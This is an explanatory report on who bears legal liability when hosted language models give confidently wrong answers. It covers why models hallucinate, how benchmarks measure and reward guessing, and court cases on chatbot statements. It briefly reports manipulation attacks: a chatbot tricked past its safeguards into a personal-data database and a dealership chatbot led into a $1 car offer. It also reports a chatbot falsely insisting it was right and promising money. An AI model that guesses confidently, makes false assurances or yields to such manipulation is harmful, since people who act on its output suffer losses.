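# Liability for confidently wrong outputs of hosted language models, and why businesses hesitate to use them for high-stakes work

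## Who is involved when a hosted model gives a wrong answer

A language model is a program that generates text from patterns it learned from an enormous body of writing. A hosted model runs on servers belonging to its maker or a cloud company, and other businesses pay to use it over the internet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell this kind of access. The provider is the company that trains the model and offers it to others. The deployer is a business that uses the model in its own service, such as a bank with a chat window on its website.

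Some of what these models generate is false or unsupported but reads exactly like the rest. This is usually called hallucination. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, points out that a model may hedge a true statement and assert a false one flatly, so the tone of an answer does not reliably show whether evidence supports it. People who act on such answers sometimes suffer losses. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for a loss. A model cannot have that duty because it is not a legal person and nobody can sue it, so one of the people or companies involved has to bear the loss.

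### One question, there and back

In a hypothetical case, a woman insures her house with a company that has an assistant on its website. Her policy covers water damage from burst pipes but explicitly excludes floods. In March she asks the assistant whether the policy pays if the river gets into the house, and it answers that flood damage is covered. She had been about to buy separate flood cover elsewhere for $500 a year, but decides not to. In November the river floods her house. Repairs cost $40,000, and her insurer refuses to pay because of the exclusion.

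The customer controlled only how she phrased the question, what she mentioned about herself, and what she did with the answer. Her question went first to the insurer's application, the software behind the chat window, which added instructions she never saw (be polite, discuss only our products, keep it short). Those instructions came from the insurer or from an integrator, a software firm that builds the assistant for the insurer. Next the application searched the insurer's own documents and attached the passages that best matched her question, a step known as retrieval. The insurer decides which documents are in that collection, including whether to keep last year's policy wording, and whether the search covers this customer's policy or only a general brochure. Suppose the search returned a page headed "Water damage", which is about burst pipes.

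The application then sent the bundle to the model, either directly to the provider or through a cloud host that runs the model on its own machines. Only the provider chooses the training text, the training method and the tests before release. The insurer picks from the versions on sale, while the provider decides which ones to sell and when to change or withdraw them. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that providers alter models and their safety layers after release and that deployers alter documents and instructions, so the system that a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later. Anyone who tries in November to find out why the assistant gave that answer in March may find that the March system no longer exists, and will depend on whatever logs the insurer and the provider kept.

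Finally, the text came back to the application, where the insurer had its last chance to prevent a wrong answer from misleading the customer. The insurer decides whether to show a link to the policy wording or a warning that a machine wrote the answer, and whether to send questions about cover to a person instead. It also decides whether a person reviews answers before customers see them. Live chat usually has no such review because customers expect a reply within seconds.

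The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), published by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS, splits an AI system into layers and assigns every component to exactly one accountable party. In its worked example, an attacker tricks a chatbot into bypassing its safeguards and gets into a database of personal details. The provider is responsible for the model's weakness to such tricks and for documenting it, and the cloud platform for keeping clients' systems separate. The application's developer is responsible for the checks that should have kept the chatbot out of the database, and the deploying organisation for deciding which data the chatbot could reach. Under the same scheme, the provider would be responsible if the model wrongly counted a river flood as "water damage", the integrator if the search found the text on burst pipes but missed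 the flood exclusion, and the insurer for letting the assistant answer questions about cover without anyone checking.

A chart that gives each component one owner is a sensible way to organise repairs, but it works less well for assigning blame, because every component may have done roughly what its maker intended. The page on burst pipes was accurate, and the search found the closest match. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, observe that some risks arise from interactions between different firms' components and appear only once the system is in use. The chart does not assign those risks to anyone. It also does not bind a court, which will apply the contracts between the parties and the general law.

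### The parties and their contracts

The terms for the parties vary between texts, which causes confusion. Under the EU's AI Act, a "provider" can be a firm that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name or trademark. An insurer whose assistant carries its own brand may therefore be a provider, even though another company trained the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) separates the roles of model provider, system provider and deployer under the Act. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains that a deployer that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose legally becomes a provider. Reed and colleagues call the insurer the "user" and the integrator the "deployer".

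*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, adds an "upstream provider", defined as whoever supplied the component that failed. Who that is depends on what went wrong. If the model misread a correct page, the upstream provider is the company that trained it. If the insurer left an obsolete policy document in its own collection, the insurer is its own upstream provider and has little basis for blaming the model.

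The legal position of these parties depends first on who has a contract with whom. The insurer normally has a contract with the provider, or with the cloud host through which it buys access. The customer's contract is with the insurer, through her policy and perhaps the website's terms. She has none with the provider, which she may never have heard of. Some people have no contract with anyone in the chain. Suppose the customer asks for a builder to repair the floor and the assistant falsely replies that a local firm has gone bankrupt. That firm never used the assistant or agreed to any terms, and it may learn of the statement only when it loses work.

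In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of judges, lawyers and people from industry, published a legal statement on how English law handles harm from AI. Whittaker, a member of the statement's expert group, summarizes it in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. He reports that companies in the supply chain divide losses mainly by contract, and that where there is no contract, the main route to compensation is a negligence claim. Courts don't have to follow the statement, but it carries more weight than it otherwise would because very few AI liability cases have reached judgment.

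Contracts do not necessarily put the loss on the party that could most easily have prevented it. Reed and colleagues describe how knowledge is spread along the chain. The provider knows how its model tends to fail but not what people will use it for. The insurer knows its policies and customers but may never hear of weaknesses the provider found in testing. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to spot a risk or prevent the harm.

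### Wrong answers and wrong actions

The flood answer was false because it contradicted the policy. An answer can also be true but unsuitable. "Your policy covers water damage" is correct for burst pipes, but it would mislead someone who asked about a river. A statement that was true of last year's policy is a similar case. Chaturvedi and colleagues define hallucination more broadly than most, counting accurate but unresponsive answers along with falsehoods, self-contradictions, confusion about dates and breaches of a stated norm. For questions of liability, it helps to treat true answers separately, since a customer who complains of one has to show that its omissions misled her.

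An offensive answer is a different kind of failure. An insult or slur may make no factual claim, so checking it against policy documents would not catch it. Much of the damage is to the deployer's reputation.

Agents are models connected to other software so that they can act as well as write. According to Reed and colleagues, the human sets the goal, and the system chooses the means, calls on other tools or AI systems, and carries out transactions and payments itself. If the customer already had separate flood cover, an agent with access to her accounts could act on the same misreading and cancel that cover as a duplicate. A false answer does harm through a person who believes it, and she might check it first, but the agent would cancel the cover before anyone could check.

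The difference between a model's statement and an autonomous act can be small. CoSAI cites a customer who manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The chatbot only produced words, but an agent with access to the dealership's sales system could have processed the order. Summaries of the taskforce's view on such autonomous acts differ slightly in strength. Whittaker describes developers and deployers as "likely" to be liable for the resulting harm unless it was unforeseeable, while the law firm Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* describes them as only possibly liable.

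### What people lose

The kind of loss matters legally at least as much as the kind of error. A wrong dose from a health assistant can injure someone. Wrong instructions for draining a boiler can damage property, such as a kitchen, and the invented bankruptcy damaged the builder's reputation. Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to their property. The standard example is a factory that loses a day's production because a contractor down the road cut through a power cable.

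American courts have generally been less willing to hear negligence claims for pure economic loss than for injury or property damage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for members of Congress.

The customer's loss in the flood case is probably purely economic rather than property damage, because the river would have wrecked the house whatever the assistant had written. The wrong answer cost her the insurance money she would have received from the separate policy, less the $500 premium she saved. If that policy would have paid in full, she lost $39,500. Many of the losses a business assistant can cause are of this type, because people so often ask about prices, refunds, deadlines and insurance cover.

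A regulator can also fine an insurer for misleading its customers. The money goes to the state, so the fine is in addition to anything the insurer owes the customer.

### The legal vocabulary

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim money even without a contract. The most common is negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care towards someone to whom care was owed. According to the Congressional Research Service, an American claimant must ordinarily prove a duty of care, a breach of it, an injury of a kind the law recognises, and a sufficiently direct causal link between the breach and the injury. A wrong answer does not prove carelessness by itself. Slaughter and May report that the taskforce suggests courts should look for careless decisions in design, testing and deployment that allowed the answer to appear.

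Strict liability does not depend on proof of carelessness. Its best-known form covers defective products, where the injured person must still prove that there was a defect and that it caused the injury. People sometimes confuse strict liability with vicarious liability, under which an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs even if the employer did nothing wrong. According to Whittaker's summary, nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because it is not a person, but an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who uses one carelessly.

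Three further terms belong to contracts. A warranty is a promise that a product or service has a stated quality, for instance that a model will perform as its documentation describes. If the promise proves untrue, the other party can claim even if no one was careless. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses from a specified kind of claim. Microsoft has promised to cover copyright claims arising from use of its Copilot assistant. Steep, who heads a Stanford technology programme, points out in the essay *Unlimited Liability* that this promise would not help a business whose assistant gave bad financial or medical guidance. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other. It applies only to claims under that contract, so a cap agreed between provider and insurer does not reduce what the insurer owes its customer.

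### Three claims from one sentence

The customer would most naturally claim against the insurer. The assistant was on the insurer's website, under its name, and she relied on the answer when she gave up the separate cover. Slaughter and May expect that an English court would probably treat a website chatbot's statements as made by the business or on its behalf. The insurer would reply that the policy wording was clear and that she should have read it. She could also claim against the provider, but she has no contract with it, so she would have to prove that a company that did not know of her was negligent and liable for a purely economic loss. Whittaker reports that the developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses that it could not foresee or that nobody tested properly.

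If the insurer pays, it may try to recover the money from the provider. The dispute would then be mainly about their contract: whether the false answer broke a warranty, whether any indemnity covers this kind of claim, and how high the liability cap is.

The insurer probably has a liability policy of its own, and it can ask the company that sold the policy to pay for the customer's claim. That company will care much less about who was at fault than about whether the policy covers mistakes by software and whether an exclusion (a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy) applies to them.

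Each of these claims depends on a different relationship, so the outcome of one does not settle the others. The insurer could owe the customer $39,500, recover only $5,000 from the provider because their contract caps the amount, and recover nothing under its own policy because that policy excludes errors by AI. The insurer would then have to cover the remaining $34,500 itself.

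## Why models state falsehoods with confidence, and how often

The insurer in the flood case lost $34,500 over one false sentence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace such sentences to the two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text of a very large corpus and becomes what developers call a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model so that it answers questions, follows instructions and avoids certain mistakes. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces falsehoods and that post-training fails to remove them because of the way developers test their models.

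### How pretraining produces falsehoods

A base model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text and generates text by sampling from those probabilities. Training raises the probability of text that resembles the training data. Spelling, grammar and tone follow patterns that recur in millions of examples, so models learn them very well. A private person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only from text that mentions it.

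In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong and all in the requested format. The model had learned how birthdays are written from many people's birthdays, but it could have learned Kalai's only from the few pages that mention it. Fluent wording is therefore poor evidence of accuracy, because a model can learn how to write a kind of statement while learning almost nothing about the particular case.

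To turn this into a theorem, Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with sorting them. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are falsehoods picked at random. A language model can take this test without further training. A statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a fixed cutoff, namely one divided by the number of possible false statements. For any base model trained on error-free text, they prove that

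false output ≥ 2 × sorting mistakes − (true statements ÷ false statements) − δ

False output is the share of generated statements that are false, and sorting mistakes are the share of test items that the model misclassifies. The next term is the ratio of possible true statements to possible false ones. It is tiny for birthdays, because each correct date has 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output above the cutoff and the share of the training text above it.

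The factor of two arises because both kinds of sorting mistake lead to false output, and each kind comes from only half of the test, so its weight doubles when measured over the whole output. A falsehood that the model wrongly passes has a probability above the cutoff, so the model will sometimes generate it. If the model wrongly fails a truth, it has given too little probability to something that makes up a real share of the training text. When δ is small, the missing probability must go to other statements below the cutoff, and nearly all of those are false.

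### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the number of mistakes depends on how much the corpus leaves out. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this from the number of items that appear exactly once. If a birdwatcher's list of 1,000 sightings includes 200 species seen only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a species not on the list. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in a corpus appear once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The birthdays that appear once help estimate how many other people the corpus never mentions, and are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

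The exact bound is a little weaker. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where W is the number of possible wrong answers to each question and N is the number of training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model with 364 wrong dates per person and 20% of facts seen once, the minimum error rate is about 18% if N is 100 million, but only about 8% if N is 1 million. The smaller corpus does not make the model more reliable. It only makes Turing's estimate less certain, so the theorem guarantees less.

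The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask the same kinds of question as appear in training. The researchers expect real models to do worse where these assumptions fail. They also assume that the right answer to one question gives no hint about any other, but models can do better where that is false. For instance, many home insurance policies exclude floods, so a model that has never seen a particular policy may still guess correctly that it excludes them.

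*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an earlier version of the result that did not include questions or the option of answering "I don't know". According to *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, one form of that earlier bound becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of statements missing from it. A further assumption about how probabilities are spread removes the problem.

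### Why a system can avoid hallucinating

The theorem in the 2023 paper covers only calibrated base models, although the paper's title suggests that hallucination is unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample, a program that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but it is very bad at predicting ordinary text. Post-training can make a model somewhat more like this program by teaching it to abstain, which means saying that it does not know instead of guessing.

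*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) summarizes a separate proof that any computable language model must hallucinate on some questions. The proof defines the "truth" so that it differs from the model's answers on at least one question. Abstaining doesn't seem to avoid this result, because each question in that setting has exactly one correct output, so an honest "I don't know" normally counts as a hallucination too.

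Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude from these two results that organisations must govern hallucination rather than wait for it to go away. That is sensible advice for a business buying a model today, but the theorems don't establish it. One describes models before post-training, and in the other, abstaining earns no credit. People have to measure how often a finished product guesses.

### Tests that reward guessing

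Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Guessing a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average than answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave some, but its grading instructions could still score a passable answer containing a falsehood above an abstention. A developer who tunes a model to do well on such tests will end up with a model that guesses.

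They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining when p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) > 0. Multiplying through by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t. So answering is better only if the chance of being right, p, exceeds the threshold, t.

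With a confidence threshold of t = 0.9, a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses 9, and abstaining scores 0. At 80% confidence, a model's expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should abstain. At 95%, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer. At exactly 90%, the two choices are worth the same. Ordinary benchmarks set t at zero, so mistakes lose no points and any guess is worth making.

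A business can work out a confidence threshold from its own costs, since the penalty is the cost of a mistake divided by the value of a right answer. Suppose a correct answer saves the insurer $5 of staff time. If every wrong answer about floods cost it $34,500, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 99.98% likely to be right. Most wrong answers would cost far less, because many customers would check the policy or never have a flood. But even an average cost of $95 would put the threshold at 95%. Kalai and colleagues think it is impractical to build real-world harms into general benchmarks because those harms differ so much between uses, but a deployer has to consider only its own uses.

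Abstaining also has a drawback, because a customer who gets no answer has to ask someone else. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a small experiment with 50 questions on older OpenAI models. Telling GPT-4o to abstain when it lacked evidence eliminated false answers, but the model also declined 10% of the questions it could have answered.

### Calibration, and where the doubt goes

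A confidence threshold is useful only if the model can estimate reasonably well how likely it is to be right. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers an 80% chance of being correct, about 80% of them are. Calibration is different from accuracy. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

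Pretraining tends to produce good calibration, because a model whose probabilities are systematically too high or too low could predict text better by correcting them. Post-training can undo some of this. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less so afterwards.

A calibrated model can still sound certain because its uncertainty lies in how it spreads probability over possible answers, and the reader sees only one of them. For example, a model that gives all 365 dates the same probability is perfectly calibrated about a birthday it doesn't know, yet each time someone asks, it may write a single date with no sign of doubt. DeepSeek's uncertainty was visible only in the differences between its three answers.

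A deployer can use this by asking the same question several times. In an example from Chaturvedi and colleagues, ten answers to a clinical question fall into three groups by meaning, of seven, two and one. That disagreement is a reason to check the majority answer before trusting it. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it works with a hosted model, but it cannot catch an error that the model makes every time. If the flood assistant received the page on burst pipes at every attempt, it might well give the same wrong answer ten times.

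### How to read a hallucination rate

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in subjects such as law, health and business from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, does penalise guessing. Its net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores abstentions, which is the scoring rule above with t = 0.5. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one on its difficult questions.

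The test also has a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or got only partly right. The rate measures what a model does when it lacks the answer, not how often it lacks the answer, so a model with a lower rate can make more false statements. If one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets 6 wrong and declines 4, its hallucination rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%, although only 6% of its responses are false. If another answers 40 correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 48, its rate is 12 out of 60, or 20%, but it has made twice as many false statements.

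In November 2026 the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Effort is a setting for how much computation a model spends before it answers. In October the firm's article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort. At high effort, the rate was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Differences this large between leading models suggest that guessing depends heavily on the developer's choices.

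The published scores imply what share of all questions a model gets wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort got 68% of questions right and had a net score of 46, so it must have got 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 58.6% of questions right and 4.6% wrong. The last three rows of the table apply the scoring rule to those results.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort |
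|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 58.6 |
| Wrong | 22 | 4.6 |
| Declined or partly right | 10 | 36.8 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Score if mistakes cost nothing (t = 0) | 68 | 58.6 |
| Score if a mistake costs 1 point (t = 0.5) | 46 | 54 |
| Score if a mistake costs 9 points (t = 0.9) | −130 | about 17 |

Fable answers more questions correctly and would be the better choice for a quiz. But when a mistake does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, Fable's guesses would make it worse than no assistant. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a model told about the heavier penalty might have abstained more often.

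These figures also depend on the choice of questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November is not directly comparable with the 51%. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a "hallucination rate" of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% within hours, as Fortune (2026) found from archived copies. The tests that gave 2% and 51% for the same model almost certainly measure different things. To interpret such a figure, a buyer needs to know what the questions were and what the percentage is a share of.

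### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

AA-Omniscience tests recall, but many business assistants use retrieval, as the insurer's did. Retrieval directly addresses the problem of rare facts, since a model given the right policy does not need to have memorised it. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucination, but point out that training that rewards guessing still encourages a model to guess when the search finds nothing useful.

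Chatbots that search the web sometimes repeat errors they find there. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test in which six chatbots produced more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. Many errors came from inaccurate websites that seemed to be partly AI-generated. ChatGPT listed a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri. Better sources existed, but the States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI sent voters to their state's official election site less than half the time.

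A model can also misread a good source. In Cossio's example, an article reports that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary states that the regulator rejected it. Researchers call this an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the text supplied to the model. Adding more documents does not fix it. A deployer can use software to check whether the source supports each claim in an answer. In an example from Chaturvedi and colleagues, the source supports three of four claims, so the answer scores 0.75. If the deployer has set a minimum of 0.85, a person reviews the answer.

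Errors that confuse two people or companies with similar names are harder to spot. Suppose someone asks the insurer's assistant about a local builder, and the search returns a court notice about a bankrupt firm with almost the same name in another city. The assistant then reports that the local builder is bankrupt. The notice is accurate and the model has read it correctly, but the notice is about a different company. A link to it would make the false answer look more trustworthy.

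### Two practical tests: legal research and voting

Legal research was an early test of how well retrieval prevents hallucination, because some vendors had advertised that retrieval would eliminate invented cases. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford put more than 200 questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it, so a real case cited with the wrong ruling counted. They ran the tests in 2024, on products that used much weaker models than those now on sale.

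A newer benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, covers legal work more broadly. Artificial Analysis built this version with Harvey, a legal AI company. It contains 120 private tasks in 24 areas of practice, and graders check each finished piece against its source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This rule is harsh, but lawyers also get little credit for the rest of a brief that cites an invented precedent.

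Voting rules are a simpler subject, and official answers are free online. Before the US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search services. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) describe the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers took their questions from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, but only 5.9% could have misled a voter into, for example, missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. The smaller figure matters more for liability because an error that changes nobody's behaviour rarely causes a loss.

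Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner report that about a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Across all election questions in their study, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that a Forum AI study of four chatbots had found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers. The two studies used different questions and products, so the difference in their error rates does not measure progress.

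Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive during the voting test because part of it used the company's developer interface instead of the public website, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic's explanation, if correct, should still worry deployers, because businesses normally connect their own software to a hosted model through the developer interface. An insurer that tries out a chatbot on the provider's website may be testing a system with safeguards that its own assistant will lack.

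## When a business answers for what its chatbot tells customers

The woman whose house flooded must first show that the assistant's answer that she was covered counts as the insurer's statement. Lawyers call this attribution, which means treating a system's words as those of the company that uses it. Attribution alone does not make the insurer liable, since a correct answer that her policy excluded floods would also have been the insurer's statement. The court must still decide whether the statement was false, careless and harmful.

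Two older doctrines, vicarious liability and agency, produce similar results but require a second legal person. For vicarious liability, that person is usually an employee. For agency, it is an agent, someone with authority to speak or make contracts for another, such as a broker who sells policies in an insurer's name. A chatbot is neither an employee nor an agent in the legal sense, even though the software industry calls some of its products agents.

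Courts dealt with this long before language models by treating a computer as its user's tool. Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, cites *State Farm v. Bockhorst*, in which a US appeals court in 1972 held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. The judges reasoned that a computer does only what its human programmers direct. That reasoning fits a language model less well, because nobody at the insurer wrote the sentence about floods. Low (2024), in an email discussion headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, thinks the difference is irrelevant. He argues that a business may make statements with predictable or random technology, but should expect liability if they are false. This seems right, since a shop that set its prices by rolling dice would still be quoting those prices to its customers.

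### A refund for a funeral flight

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. It replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after the trip.

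Moffatt paid the ordinary fare both ways and applied for the discount on November 17. In February 2023 an airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link, and the two sides could not agree on a refund. Moffatt then brought a claim without a lawyer.

Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as negligent misrepresentation, the tort of carelessly making a false or misleading statement that someone reasonably relies on. The last column of the table applies the tort's five elements to the flood case.

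| Element | Air Canada | The flood customer |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Yes, because the airline was selling a service to a consumer | Likely, because she was already the insurer's customer |
| False or misleading statement | The reply contradicted the airline's policy | The reply contradicted the flood exclusion |
| Carelessness | The airline did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate | Depends on how the insurer built and tested the assistant |
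| Reasonable reliance | Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website over another | Disputed, because she had the policy wording |
| Resulting loss | C$650.88 | $39,500, if she would otherwise have bought flood cover |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers described this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a phrase that news reports often attribute to the airline. The argument would have been weak even for human staff, since employers ordinarily answer for what their employees tell customers. Rivers called it "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of a website for which the airline was responsible.

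He also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have followed the link, because Air Canada had not explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot or why customers should check one part of its website against another. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man because its chatbot provided inaccurate information* (Thompson, 2024) concludes that a link to the real policy will not protect a business whose chatbot has summarized it wrongly. This matters for retrieval-based assistants, many of which attach a link to every answer.

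The airline also cited the terms of its tariff in its defence, but it never gave the tribunal a copy of them. A company that submits its terms might have a stronger defence.

Rivers based the damages on the fare of about C$380 each way that an airline employee had quoted to Moffatt by phone. He calculated that the two flights should have cost C$979.48 with taxes and charges, and that Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36. He awarded the difference of C$650.88 as damages, and interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. Rivers made two arithmetic errors of C$10 each, both to Moffatt's disadvantage. The fares and taxes he lists give a difference of C$670.88.

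### What later courts have made of it

Other courts do not have to follow *Moffatt*. The tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000, and Rivers decided this one on written submissions. Wong points out in *Chatbots duty of care* that Rivers cited no authority for finding that the airline owed a duty to a chatbot user. Sookman regrets that the ruling barely explains why the airline was careless. Air Canada could have described how it built and tested the chatbot and argued that the answer was wrong but not negligent. It offered no such evidence, so nobody knows whether the argument would have worked.

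The chatbot in *Moffatt* may not have been a language model. An Air Canada spokesperson said the company developed it before generative AI was available, according to CBA National's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*. If so, a person probably wrote or approved the misleading sentence, and that is easier to call careless than one wrong answer from a model that usually gets the question right. The case also leaves open whether a customer can reasonably rely on a chatbot she knows makes mistakes.

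A German court has since reached the same view on attribution in a generative AI case. According to Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, the website chatbot of Aesthetify, a company that offers Botox and similar treatments, described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither doctor held. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a regional consumer association, sued. On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop using such titles for doctors who had not completed the training. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct.

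DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) presents the two cases as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. But the German case supports only part of *Moffatt*. The association sought to stop the statements rather than to get compensation, so the court did not have to decide whether any patient had reasonably relied on them or lost money. The judgment was not yet final in June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

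In a Chinese case from late 2025, by contrast, a court found the provider not liable. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) describes a man who asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and got false information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the provider there for 9,999 yuan.

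The court dismissed his claim. It held that the chatbot was not the provider's agent, representative or messenger, and that nothing showed the provider had used it to communicate an intention to pay. It also held that the man could not reasonably rely on a promise of payment from a system whose output is inherently uncertain. The court required proof of fault for the false information and found none. The provider had used the industry's usual methods of improving accuracy and had displayed prominent warnings, and the man had suffered no actual harm.

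The Hangzhou case arose in a different legal system, but its facts also differ from *Moffatt* in a way that would probably matter anywhere. Moffatt asked an airline about its own fares, which it knew better than anyone, while the man in Hangzhou asked a technology company's chatbot about somebody else's university. His better argument concerned the chatbot's offer of 100,000 yuan, since a company does know what it is willing to pay, but few people would believe that a company would offer a stranger that much money in the middle of an argument about a campus. A promise of a $30 refund from a shop's chatbot is much more believable, and the Hangzhou reasoning would be harder to apply to it.

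### The one-dollar car and other hard cases

The buyer of the $1 Chevrolet would have to rely on contract law instead of negligence. A contract needs an offer, which is a statement of willingness to be bound on definite terms, and an acceptance of it. No court ruled on this episode, but even if one attributed the chatbot's words to the dealership, the buyer would probably lose, because he had instructed the chatbot to agree with everything he wrote and to call each reply a legally binding offer. In common-law countries, a buyer generally cannot enforce a price that he knows the seller has stated by mistake.

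A more plausible price would make the case difficult. If the chatbot had quoted $57,000 for a car listed at $60,000, without being manipulated, the buyer would have had no reason to suspect a mistake, because dealers often give discounts of that size. The dealership would have to argue that the chatbot was only inviting him to negotiate, or that the website's terms required a signed order. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement does not help here because, as Whittaker notes, it leaves out the formation of contracts by AI.
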